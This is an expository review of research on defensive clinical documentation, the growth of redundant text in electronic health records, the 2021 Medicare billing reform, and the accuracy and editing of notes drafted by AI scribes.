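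Lorenc and colleagues cite a review in which about half the studies found lower health spending after liability reforms and half found no significant effect. Andrew cites a 2022 study by Zabinski and Black, who found that some kinds of nonfatal harm to patients became more common in states that capped damages. Liability therefore seems to affect hospital care, but neither finding concerns what doctors write. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, which measured how notes grew at one academic medical center, describes evidence on the causes of note bloat as lacking. The belief that legal risk made notes longer still rests almost entirely on what clinicians say.

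### Hedged reports

The evidence on hedging is newer and more limited. Watkin-Bennett and White (2026), in *Sonographers' perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation*, interviewed six sonographers in Britain's National Health Service. All six said fear of litigation affected their work, and many said they felt driven to use ambiguous language in their reports. "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive," one said. Another described writing cautiously but wondered whether that counted as defensive.

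A hedge in an ultrasound report may not be defensive. Ultrasound has limits, and "cannot exclude a small lesion" is the right wording when the sonographer cannot exclude one. A hedge becomes defensive when it expresses more doubt than the sonographer has. The doctor who receives the report cannot tell which kind it is and may order another scan to be safe. If sonographers hedge everything, they also lose the ability to signal real doubt in their reports.

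Watkin-Bennett recruited six volunteers through her own social media accounts, so her study cannot show how common this is. Because it excluded anyone whom an employer or regulator had ever investigated, it does suggest that people can start hedging without going through an investigation. Similarly, a physiotherapist who had been through a lawsuit reported wording notes more carefully and including more detail in *The lived experiences of UK physiotherapists involved in Cauda Equina Syndrome litigation*, a study of claims over a spinal emergency that physiotherapists can miss.

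### Omission under Indiana's abortion law

Clinicians sometimes tell interviewers about omissions that leave no trace in the record. After Indiana banned most abortions in August 2023, Alexander, LaRoche and colleagues spent six weeks observing one urban emergency department there and interviewed 20 clinicians, mostly doctors, for *Impact of Abortion Bans on Emergency Care for Patients With Vaginal Bleeding* (2026). Bleeding in pregnancy is a common emergency, and a miscarriage can look the same as a self-induced abortion.

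Nearly all the clinicians were unsure what they had to write down. Some had begun to leave out details such as whether the patient wanted the pregnancy. One said they had never written much about this and now left it out entirely. Their notes recorded only that the pregnancy was viable, how many weeks along it was, and that the patient had received vitamins and a referral, so a later reader would not notice that anything was missing.

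Other clinicians kept information out of the record by not asking for it. One no longer asked patients whether they had had an abortion or taken any medication, for fear of becoming legally responsible for reporting the patients. When a clinician doesn't ask, the note will match a recording of the visit, and only an interview like this one can reveal the omission. Many of the clinicians thought the answer made no difference to treatment, so the gap may have done little medical harm in most cases. A few disagreed and wanted every detail.

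These clinicians were mostly trying to protect patients, so much of what they did isn't defensive documentation in the usual sense. But the mechanism is the same, because they were writing for a hostile reader who might never appear. Some of them also wrongly believed that Indiana punishes women who end their own pregnancies.

The same fear could make a note longer. The clinician who had stopped asking about abortion also treated a woman whose pregnancy would have killed her, and certified in the chart, in several ways, that her condition was life-threatening. The law made an exception for this treatment, so the reasons for it were worth recording at length. Alexander and colleagues call documentation a "double-edged sword" for these clinicians, who worried that a sparse note would leave them unable to defend their decisions and that a full one would expose the patient. The study relied on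 interviews at a single hospital and did not measure how the charts changed. Almost all participants said easy access to the hospital's lawyers and obstetricians had helped.

### Forms that show something was done

Clinicians also add text by completing forms, such as the much-criticized suicide risk assessments that many countries require psychiatrists to make for each patient. Lundahl (2025), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, gathers evidence that these assessments predict very little. Up to 99.8% of patients rated as high risk do not die by suicide in the near future, and nearly half of all patients who eventually die by suicide had previously been rated as low risk.

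Lundahl argues that suicide risk assessments remain in use because a completed form lets a psychiatrist or hospital show that they took the danger seriously, whether or not it helped the patient. After a suicide, regulators tend to demand more checklists, and investigators concentrate on whether staff completed them. In England, official guidance now advises against using the assessments to predict suicide, but it still calls for a written account of risk in the treatment plan, and clinicians still use the assessments widely.

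This is an ethical argument based on other people's research, and it does not establish why any particular psychiatrist fills in the form. Lundahl acknowledges that many may believe it works. The argument is more persuasive about institutions, which keep asking for the form despite the evidence. Lundahl also describes how defensive documentation can turn into defensive medicine. Once a psychiatrist has written "high risk", it becomes hard to send the patient home, and Lundahl thinks some patients end up in hospital against their will as a result.

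### Whether defensive charting works

Defensive documentation can protect clinicians less than they expect. Ghaith, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice*, searched a legal database for American lawsuits in which documentation was a central issue, and found several where a form gave the doctor less protection than expected. In one, a man with a severe headache signed a form accepting the risks of leaving the emergency department before doctors had finished their tests. He died days later of a ruptured aneurysm. The court did not accept the form as sufficient evidence that the doctor had properly explained the danger or tried hard enough to keep him there, and the verdict was $9 million. In a similar case involving chest pain, the form gave the doctor some protection, since the jury held the doctor responsible for only half the damages.

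Default text can hurt a doctor's legal defense. If a template inserts "no chest pain" into the note of a patient who came in with chest pain, the patient's lawyer can use the mistake to portray the doctor as careless about everything else. Late additions are worse. In one case, after a patient had died, a doctor added a note to the chart saying the patient had declined a heart tracing. This may have been true, but the software had logged the time of the entry, and the doctor settled for $3 million.

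Ghaith and colleagues chose these cases to teach lessons. Their collection cannot show how often defensive writing succeeds, because when a lawyer decides not to sue after seeing a form or a long note, no case reaches the database.

*National Study Highlights the Magnitude of Clinical Documentation Errors on Malpractice Risk* (2024), from the malpractice insurer CRICO, summarizes an analysis of more than 65,000 American malpractice cases closed between 2014 and 2023. One in five involved a documentation failure, and the odds of a payment to the patient were more than twice as high in those cases. In surgery, 53% of cases with a documentation problem ended in payment, compared with 31% of the others. Even when the defense won without paying the patient, cases with documentation problems cost more to defend, an average of $67,000 compared with $44,000.

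The analysis separates missing facts from missing reasoning. In the cough note, a missing fact would be the patient's smoking history, and missing reasoning would be the explanation of why the X-ray could wait. Feldman, a surgeon who advises CRICO's data division, gives figures for both:

| Problem with the record | Share of documentation cases | Odds of payment, compared with cases without the problem |
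|---|---|---|
| Too little about clinical findings | 30% | 2.8 times |
| No clinical rationale | Just over 10% | 3.6 times |
| Illegible | Under 5% | 3.8 times |

Missing facts came up about three times as often as missing reasoning, but missing reasoning had the stronger association with payment. CRICO's staff suggest that reasoning may matter so much because juries judge a decision years later, knowing that it turned out badly. Guarino and Tremont, in *The Critical Role of Clinical Documentation in Medical Liability*, write that a choice that looks questionable in hindsight may still be defensible if the chart contains a thoughtful reason for it. In CRICO's *Documentation Benchmark*, Jonathan Einbinder, a doctor who helped lead the analysis, says that even a wrong decision may be defensible if the chart contains such a reason.

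These figures do not prove that writing down the reasons would have saved the money. Cases with documentation problems also involved worse injuries: 50% resulted in severe harm or death, compared with 41% of other cases, according to CRICO's *For the Record* (2024). Guarino and Tremont quote a CRICO analyst who suspects that illegible writing is a marker for poor record-keeping in general. Missing rationale could be a marker too, since some doctors may have recorded no reason because they had no good one. Those doctors would have lost because of the decision rather than the note.

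Canadian evidence supports the same conclusion but has similar limits. Smith, Lemay and colleagues (2023), in *Medico-legal issues related to emergency physicians' documentation in Canadian emergency departments*, examined 1,628 lawsuits and complaints involving emergency doctors. In 24% of them, expert reviewers had criticized the doctor's notes as absent or too thin. The researchers read 79 of these cases closely and found 117 such criticisms, 69 of them about the assessment and investigation of the patient. That category includes both missing facts, such as abnormal vital signs, and missing reasoning, such as why the doctor had ruled out a more serious diagnosis. In one composite example, a doctor did not record why they had skipped a scan for a spinal emergency. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not say whether better notes would have changed any outcome. They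 also list the effect of note bloat on liability as a question for future research.

Insurers' advice on length is not entirely consistent. A CRICO claims representative told Guarino and Tremont, "The more detailed your note, the better your defense." But COPIC's *Tipping the Scales*, a malpractice insurer's summary of the same data, reports that copying and pasting raises the likelihood of a payment by nearly 80%. The two can be reconciled if the detail has to be specific to the patient and the day. Padding a note with copied text and default findings makes it longer without adding such detail, and risks introducing contradictions that a lawyer could find.

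Insurers want doctors to record why they acted, so a doctor who leaves out the tumor to be safe is going against the advice of the people who would pay for the defense. But that advice does not extend to every kind of candor. In Baker Donelson's *Improve Documentation for Compliance, Med/Mal Defense*, a lawyer for another malpractice insurer lists admissions of wrongdoing and gratuitous criticism of colleagues among the things clinicians should keep out of a chart. Some of this is reasonable, since a doctor who criticizes an earlier decision may not know what the first doctor knew. Suppose, however, that the woman's X-ray at four weeks shows a tumor, and her doctor now thinks the smoking history was a poor reason to wait. Under this advice, the doctor would leave the original reasons in the chart and save the second thoughts for an internal review, which the law may shield from the patient's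 lawyer.

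## Note bloat: how it is measured and what caused it

Clinicians say that fear of lawsuits makes them write more, but researchers have to measure the notes themselves to learn how much notes have grown and how much of that growth had other causes. Extra length is easy to count, but whether the extra text is helpful depends on the reader. Researchers therefore usually count repeated text instead, which software can detect across millions of notes.

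### Counting repeated words

In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Adam Rule and colleagues studied 2.7 million notes from office visits at Oregon Health & Science University in Portland between 2009 and 2018. They measured length in words. To measure redundancy, they used software to align each note with the patient's previous one and calculated the share of the newer note's words that matched in the same order.

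One line of the invented cough note can serve as an example. At the first visit the doctor wrote, "Never smoked. Started lisinopril for high blood pressure five weeks ago." Suppose the doctor updates that line at a follow-up visit four weeks later:

> Never smoked. Started lisinopril for high blood pressure nine weeks ago, stopped four weeks ago. Cough gone.

The first eight words match the old line, as do "weeks ago" after the changed number, so 10 of the 17 words (59%) are redundant. Yet the line is accurate, and a colleague would want all of it. Redundancy measures how much of a note repeats what a reader of earlier notes has already seen, but only a person can judge whether the repetition was worthwhile.

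Rule and colleagues calculated redundancy only when the patient had seen the same clinician at the previous visit in that specialty and the same author had written the notes for both visits. That left about 1.05 million notes. The restriction makes the comparison fair, but it misses text that clinicians copy from one another.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) also counts text repeated from other authors' notes. It marks a word as duplicated if the word belongs to a run of ten words that had already appeared anywhere in the patient's record. The updated lisinopril line contains no duplication by this test, because its longest unchanged run is eight words. In 104 million notes of all kinds from the University of Pennsylvania's health system, half of all words were duplicates, and 46% of the duplicated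 text came from a different author.

The duplicated share at Pennsylvania rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artifact, because the collection began in January 2015 and notes from the first year had fewer earlier notes to match.

A patient's record can also grow without any single note getting longer. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, researchers counted the text already on file at 731,000 emergency department visits in one large health system. The median was 5 notes and 1,735 words in 2006, and 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022. Dividing words by notes gives a rough average of about 350 words per note in 2006 and 160 in 2022, which suggests that the typical note on file was shorter in 2022 and that the growth came from the number of notes. The electronic record was also new in 2006, and the count left out anything on paper.

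### How much of the growth was new text

In Portland, the median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, an increase of 60%. Median redundancy rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. Notes grew in every group of specialties, by 50% in primary care and by 84% in adult specialties outside surgery. Epic, which makes the university's record software, had estimated that its customers' notes doubled in length over the same years, but did not explain its method.

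The two medians give a rough estimate of how many words in a typical note were new:

2009: 401 × (1 − 0.479) ≈ 209 new words

2018: 642 × (1 − 0.588) ≈ 265 new words

So the typical note gained about 56 new words and about 185 repeated ones. New text fell from 52% to 41% of the note, and readers had to look for it among nearly twice as many repeated words. These word counts are approximate because multiplying two medians does not give the true median number of new words, and because the redundancy figures come from the smaller set of notes.

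New words are not necessarily reasoning, and many of them are probably not the author's. Rule and colleagues had software logs from 2017 and 2018 that showed where each character of a note came from. In 2018, clinicians typed an average of 29.4% of a note's text, which is about 190 words in a 642-word note with 265 new words. Even if everything the clinician typed was new, the other 75 or so new words must have come from templates or from elsewhere in the chart. For example, a template that inserts today's blood pressure adds new text at every visit without anyone having thought about it.

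### Typed, copied and templated text

Other researchers have used the same kind of log in hospitals, where doctors write a progress note on each patient every day. The best-known study, published in 2017, covered 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Fierce Healthcare's *UCSF Medical Center study* reports its results, using "imported" for roughly what the Portland researchers call templated text. The most recent study, *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 60,127 notes written by residents and attendings, the senior doctors who supervise them, in the medical intensive care unit in Portland between 2017 and 2022.

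| Notes | Typed | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office visits, Portland, 2018 | 29.4% | 14.7% | 55.9% |
| Hospital progress notes, UCSF | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Intensive care, residents, Portland | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Intensive care, attendings, Portland | 26% | 17% | 57% |

Copying is much more common in hospital notes than in office notes, probably because yesterday's note is a convenient starting point for today's. The intensive care residents' notes had a median length of 10,690 characters, which Grattan and colleagues equate to three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. The attendings' median was 1,922 characters.

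The residents' notes grew by 21% over the study period, from 9,196 characters to 11,092, while the typed share fell from 18% to 9%. Multiplying length by typed share, as before, gives a rough estimate that typed text fell from about 1,650 characters per note to about 1,000, whereas new text in the office notes increased.

A reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 of the residents' notes against orders, test results and medication records, and found 521 errors, about three per note. Of these errors, 86% were in the assessment and plan, where residents should record their reasoning. Every assessment and plan contained copied text, and 46% of these sections contained text from a different author. A later reader cannot assume that the person who signed such a note came up with its reasoning, or still believed it that day.

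Most of the errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Another 58 were errors of time, statements that had once been true but no longer were. Copying the lisinopril line unchanged into the follow-up note would create this kind of error, because the patient had started the drug nine weeks before that note, not five. In NEJM's *How Did Our Medical Notes Become So Useless?* (2019), Paul Sax, an infectious disease specialist, describes notes that still list his team's advice as awaited several days after he has given it.

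Time errors became more common as the share of copied text rose and less common as the share of templated text rose. Both correlations were weak (0.22 and −0.19, on a scale where 1 and −1 are perfect). The study's design may have produced part of this result. The reviewer checked only copied text, so notes with more of it offered more chances to find an error, and notes with a larger templated share usually have a smaller copied share. The pattern is still plausible, because a template field can replace yesterday's blood results with today's, while copied text stays the same until somebody edits it. The study does not show that templated text is accurate. Longer notes did not contain more errors in total than shorter ones.

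### Payment rules and legal risk

Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians at one American teaching hospital where errors and excess text came from, and the clinicians named opaque billing requirements as a key cause. One surgeon said, "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" For the study, *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, the researchers interviewed 15 surgeons and other clinicians and spent about 100 hours watching surgical teams between September 2024 and February 2025.

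Another surgeon had written the team's standard templates by going through the financial and legal requirements and trying to meet all of them. One requirement was a minimum number of body systems in the physical examination, with the skin listed separately so that it would count. The surgeon spoke of this rule in the present tense, although by the time of the interview Medicare had stopped counting body systems for both office and hospital visits.

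A third complaint was that coders, the staff who turn notes into billing codes, insisted that surgeons record how deeply they had cut when removing dead tissue. The surgeon who described this doubted that any rule required it, but added the text because coders sent messages asking for it. Lee and colleagues also found clinicians who mistakenly believed they had to organize certain notes by body system. When clinicians are unsure what a payment rule requires, they may write more than they need to.

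The Portland data are consistent with a financial motive but do not establish one. Notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28% longer than notes for visits billed at level 3, after the researchers allowed for the year, the author and several other differences. Doctors may have written more to justify the higher fee, or patients with harder problems may have needed longer notes. The level 4 notes were also slightly less redundant, so doctors probably did not reach the higher level just by pasting in old text.

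International comparisons help separate the effect of American rules from that of the software. White (2018), in *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking*, reports on three physicians who obtained data from the software company Epic. American notes were on average four times as long as notes written with Epic's software in other countries. The physicians attributed the difference to text that American doctors add for compliance and reimbursement. That is a reasonable guess, but American doctors also face different malpractice law, and the data do not separate its effect from that of compliance and reimbursement requirements.

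Garcia and Crenner (2022), in *Comparing International Experiences With Electronic Health Records Among Emergency Medicine Physicians*, asked doctors in two countries about their record software. They interviewed six at a hospital in Kansas City and six at one near Oslo, and counted how often each group raised a topic:

| Complaint | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Financial influence | 37 | 6 |
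| Increased workload | 40 | 15 |
| Excessive or irrelevant data | 25 | 12 |

Norwegian hospitals also earn money from codes, which bring in about half of their revenue, but American payment levels depended partly on the element counts. All six Americans volunteered that their record system was mainly for billing.

Only the Americans brought up the law, and half of them did so without being asked. One said a lawyer could obtain a record of every keystroke and might use it against a doctor who had changed or deleted a trainee's mistaken entry. If doctors are afraid to delete text, legal risk can keep notes long even when nobody writes anything extra. In Norway, doctors pay into a common fund that compensates injured patients, and one Norwegian said that repercussions for a mistake were not a concern.

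The comparison involves only 12 people and counts mentions, so one talkative doctor could shift the totals. The Americans were emergency physicians, while the Norwegians were surgeons who treated emergencies. However, the interviewer asked the Norwegians directly about American complaints they had not raised themselves, which should have made the two groups look more alike. These Americans seem to have been more concerned about money than about the law. Fear of litigation was more prominent in the interview studies that Lorenc and colleagues reviewed, but those studies were designed to investigate it.

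### Software and habit

Sax admits that after someone told him his notes did not document enough of the time he spent counseling patients, he created a software shortcut that expands into a thorough description of counseling. It let him meet the demand for more text by inserting the same general description each time, rather than writing what he had told each patient.

Corby's *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* reports interviews with 22 clinicians and students at one academic center, who valued copying text for its speed and knew that it spread errors. Some felt uneasy about copying but believed they had to do it to meet their organization's documentation requirements. In the Portland intensive care unit, residents typed a smaller share of the text and used more templated text on days when they had more notes to write.

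Steinkamp and colleagues place more of the blame on the design of the record. The software requires a new document for every encounter and usually a separate one for each author, as paper charts did. Some facts about a patient stay true and important for years, and the only way to keep them in view is to copy them into the latest note. In their view, copying is a rational response to a bad filing system, and banning it would scatter the information across many notes. Telephone notes, for instance, contain little duplication, but each adds only about 42 new words, so a reader would have to open a dozen to find 500 new words.

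Software alone is unlikely to have caused note bloat. Doctors abroad wrote much shorter notes with the same company's product, and Portland had switched to electronic records by 2006, but its notes were 401 words long in 2009. Doctors there may have learned to use templates and copying more heavily over time, but Rule and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on text sources before 2017.

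They did find evidence of habit. Clinicians wrote notes 1.8% longer for each year later they had joined the university, so in the same year, a doctor who joined in 2018 would write notes about 26% longer than a similar doctor who joined in 2005. Both would have worked under the same billing rules, malpractice law and software, so the difference probably comes from the style or templates each learned at the start and kept.

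Residents and other trainees wrote notes that were 26% longer than those of other clinicians and 7 percentage points less redundant. Hospitals can use residents' notes to support a bill, but salaried trainees have little personal reason to seek a higher fee. Trainees may write more because they are less sure what they can leave out, or because a supervisor will judge them on their notes.

Some notes are long for reasons other than payment or law. *Neonatal informatics*, written by specialists in newborn care, explains that progress notes used to be the only safe way to pass on information about babies who stayed in the hospital for months. Modern software stores that information elsewhere, but many doctors still use the daily note to hand over to the next shift or to draft the discharge summary. The paper accepts that American regulation makes notes longer, but calls much of the remaining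 problem self-inflicted.

Lee and colleagues distinguished surgeons who were "active editors", correcting notes and writing their own summaries, from "passive acceptors", who used generic templates and let small errors stand. The same surgeon could be either, depending on how busy the shift was. One surgeon who never closes skin with staples found "closed with staples" in a note about their own patient, carried over from another note. The surgeon had no time to correct it and did not tell the note's author. A nurse practitioner, knowing that nobody would read the whole note, put the effort into presenting the patient aloud on rounds instead. Staff who stop relying on notes have less reason to keep them short or correct.

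### What happened when Medicare stopped counting

Medicare dropped the element counts for office visits in January 2021, creating a natural experiment in which researchers could compare notes from before and after the change. If doctors had been writing long notes mainly to reach the counts, the notes should have become shorter. The test is imperfect because the change came during a pandemic and applied to office visits nationwide at once, leaving no similar group of doctors under the old rules for comparison.

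*Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) presented data on 303,547 American clinicians from September 2020 to April 2021. Billing changed immediately after the reform, and the share of visits billed at level 5, the highest, rose by more than a fifth. Average note length did not change, and neither did the amount of text from templates, copying or typing. Organizations evidently knew about the reform, since they had started to bill under it.

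Four months may be too short for notes to change. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare*, followed 18,392 physicians in four specialties for longer, using records from a different software company. They compared the last four months of 2020 with the same months of 2021. Documentation time per visit fell in all four specialties, by amounts ranging from 6.6 seconds in orthopedics to 16.2 seconds in internal medicine. These were reductions of 4% to 5%. Documentation time had already been falling slightly before the reform, so the reform may not have caused all of the decrease.

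The reductions look less disappointing beside the official forecast, because Medicare's administrators had expected to save only 19 seconds per visit. They apparently never thought that the counts accounted for much of the time doctors spent on notes, whatever doctors believed.

Writing time is also a poor guide to note length. Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023), in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'*, examined 1.7 billion notes for Epic's research arm. Between May 2020 and April 2023, the average note grew 8.1%, from 4,628 characters to 5,002, while the average time spent writing it fell from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. This is what one would expect if software supplied more of the text. May 2020 was early in the pandemic and may have been an unusual month for office visits, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But there is no sign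 in these data of the large fall in length that the reformers wanted.

Other research is less clear. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, a review of studies on how notes change once patients can read them online, describes one study in which notes eventually became shorter and two in which they became longer. None of the three studies tested the payment reform.

Clinicians also varied a good deal around the averages. About 40% of those in the study by Bartelt and colleagues wrote shorter notes in 2023 than in 2020, and those with the largest reductions came from many specialties. In an earlier study of clinicians who shortened their notes, Apathy found that shorter templates accounted for 55% to 64% of the reduction. Among the writers of long notes, less copying accounted for another 27%. Trimming a template saves little time because nobody was typing that text, so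 a doctor could shorten a note considerably without the change showing up in the time measurements.

### Whether the reform moved effort toward reasoning

Doctors may have shifted time from one part of the note to another. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care doctors at UCSF, which had trained its staff in the new rules. In the survey, 84% reported spending less time and effort on the review of systems, the list of symptoms that Medicare used to count, and 41% reported spending less on the history and examination. For the assessment and plan, 27% reported spending more and 5% reported spending less. The doctors who felt the greatest relief were not the ones whose measured time had fallen most.

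This is the best evidence that the reform helped reasoning, but it isn't strong. It comes from what doctors at a single institution remembered. The American Medical Association, which had revised the billing guidance, paid for the study. Nobody compared the notes to see whether the extra effort had produced better explanations.

The new rules also give doctors a financial reason to write about their decisions. Medicare extended the reform to hospital and emergency visits in 2023. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* (Coleska, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) compared bills from five emergency departments before and after the change. Level 4 visits rose by about 7 percentage points and level 3 visits fell by about 8. The researchers suggest that some minor injuries now qualify for a higher level because the doctor explains why a scan was unnecessary.

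In an emergency department today, the cough note's explanation of why the X-ray could wait might therefore help support a higher fee. That rewards doctors for recording an option they rejected, but also for adding a standard sentence about options they never seriously considered. Coleska and colleagues counted billing codes and did not examine the notes, so they could not tell how often either happened.

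### Why the notes did not shrink

Perhaps habit kept the notes long. Writing for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Apathy suggested that doctors may need more time to change styles developed over years of practice. The surgical templates written to satisfy the old counts support this explanation. So does a survey of family physicians that another speaker presented alongside Apathy's results in 2022. Only 39% said the new rules had reduced their burden, and 45% named unclear guidance as an obstacle to using them. But habit explains notes that stay the same length better than it explains notes that grow by 8%. Bartelt and colleagues found that organizations whose notes grew had increased their use of copying, so some doctors' habits were getting worse.

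Legal risk may also help explain why notes kept growing, because the reform did not change malpractice law. A doctor who no longer needs to document ten body systems for the insurer may still want to in case a jury reads the chart. Apathy included the reminder "Note is a legal document" among the lessons of his study. But he did not measure legal risk, and if the threat of lawsuits stayed constant, it would not by itself explain continued growth.

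Alternatively, the counts may never have been the main cause. Doctors could meet much of the symptom count with one sentence saying that all other systems were negative, and removing that sentence makes a note more honest but only a few words shorter. However, American notes were four times as long as foreign ones, and American doctors kept naming money as the reason. The reform also removed only the counts, so payment still depends on what the note contains, and hospitals still employ coders to check it.

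The reform tested whether the counts were keeping notes long in 2021, but it could not test whether they had made notes long in the first place. Once a hospital has built a template to satisfy a rule, removing the text after the rule has gone takes extra work, and a cautious doctor may see some risk in deleting it. Leaving it in takes no effort. Payment rules could therefore have caused much of the original growth even if notes did not get shorter when Medicare repealed them. AI safety records could likewise stay long after an early reporting rule is repealed, if that rule determined their format and developers reuse the format for every new model.

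An American Medical Association editorial, summarized in Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022), pointed out that researchers could not tell from Apathy's data why notes had stayed the same, and called for interviews with doctors and studies of note quality. Researchers could also compare doctors who began practice after 2021 with older colleagues in the same clinics. If the new doctors write shorter notes than their colleagues with their own templates but equally long ones with inherited templates, habit and old payment rules would be the most likely explanation. If they write long notes with both, legal risk or the software would be a more likely cause.

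## Clinical notes drafted by AI

Templates and copying already supply much of the text in clinical notes, and AI scribes now add newly written sentences. The doctor starts a recording on a phone, the software transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a July 2026 study, reports that drafts at Stanford arrive within minutes in four sections: history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The doctor puts the sections into a note, edits them and signs it. A standard statement records that the doctor reviewed the text.

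The share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026 in surveys cited by *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a report from GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency. The products change quickly, often without notice. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) warn that an AI scribe may not work the same way in week 15 of a study as it did in week 2.

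### What the software can hear

An AI scribe drafts the note from what people say in the room. At the cough visit, it could record that the woman had never smoked and had started lisinopril five weeks earlier. If the doctor considered a tumor but didn't mention it, the scribe could include that thought only by guessing.

An AI-drafted note can leave out doubt that the doctor expressed. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used the AI scribe Abridge. The interviews took place in January and February 2026. One clinician complained that after they had said "possibly this", the draft presented the diagnosis "as if it's definitive". Others had asked about symptoms and had to put back the negative findings when the draft left them out. A psychiatry clinician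 called the drafted assessments "severely lacking", because psychiatry depends on inferring what patients mean from what they say.

Many of these clinicians had started talking to the software. They named a rash and its location when a patient pointed to it, called out findings during the examination, or summed up the plan before the patient left. This habit could make notes more faithful, since a doctor who explains a choice aloud gives the reason at the time rather than from memory that evening. But the patient is listening, and a doctor may not want to mention a possible tumor to someone with a cough. Guo and colleagues say they do not know how fully clinicians say aloud what they want in the note.

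### Errors, omissions and the score for synthesis

The randomized trials mainly measured doctors' time and exhaustion. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual methods from November 2024 to January 2025. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the usual methods, while Microsoft's DAX made no significant difference. Users of both said clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally".

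Afshar and Baumann's trial, with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, came closer to measuring reasoning. A language model graded 7,966 notes and gave its lowest average, 3.97 out of 5, to synthesis, the ability to pull the facts together. Accuracy averaged 4.44, thoroughness 4.57 and comprehensibility 4.99. In a study by Weiner and colleagues, human reviewers rated veterans' clinic notes higher on synthesis than on accuracy or thoroughness. The scales and graders differ too much to compare the scores directly, but the reversed order is consistent with a tool that is better at gathering facts than at weighing them. A good synthesis score would still not show that the doctor had done the synthesis.

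Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, counted individual errors in summaries written by seven commercial scribes. Between August 2024 and January 2025, they played the scribes recordings of eight acted consultations and compared the summaries with checked transcripts. Four doctors rated how serious each error was.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of that type rated serious |
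|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Invented content | 7.8% | 18.8% |

Omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the serious errors. The scribes did best on a headache case in which the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan, making a median of zero errors. One of their worst results was a median of five errors, on a rash the clinician was unsure about. Draper and colleagues suggest uncertainty as one possible reason, though eight scenarios are too few to confirm it. In a consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis the clinician had never mentioned, typically benign enlargement of the prostate. Because the guess is sensible, a busy doctor could easily leave it in the note.

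Studies comparing AI notes with human notes have reached different results. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarizes a Veterans Health Administration study, published in April 2026, in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Blinded raters preferred the human notes in every case. The widest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Some recordings were difficult because of accents, background noise or masks, as NEJM Clinician points out, and the AI drafts were scored without the edits a doctor would normally make.

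The human writers in that study wrote better notes than the software, but they too had only the recordings. They could not have known what the clinician in the room was thinking, so any reasoning in their notes was either spoken on the recording or the writers' own.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, published in January 2026, compared 18 notes drafted by AI scribes with clinicians' own notes on the same appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. They were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate. The sample is small, but the clinicians wrote their notes in ordinary practice, where people have less time than volunteers in a study.

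In *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* (Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), clinicians scored each section of the scribes' notes separately. The diagnostic impression averaged 4.11 out of 5 and the treatment plan 4.13, both slightly above the patient history. However, the consultations followed scripts that included the diagnosis and plan, so the software only had to report them. American clinicians on an online forum were harsher, though people who post complaints are not a fair sample of users. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (June 2026) reports broad agreement in one discussion that scribes wrote good histories, but one commenter called their assessments and plans "borderline useless".

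### What clinicians change before signing

A doctor's unspoken thoughts can enter an AI-drafted note mainly through edits, and most doctors make few. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, published in April 2026, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 drafts, though individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They signed 14.9% of the drafts unchanged. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, from May 2026, covered 248 notes and found that doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero.

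Light editing could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them closely. The number of changed words does not show which, because adding a single word, such as "likely", can restore uncertainty that the draft left out.

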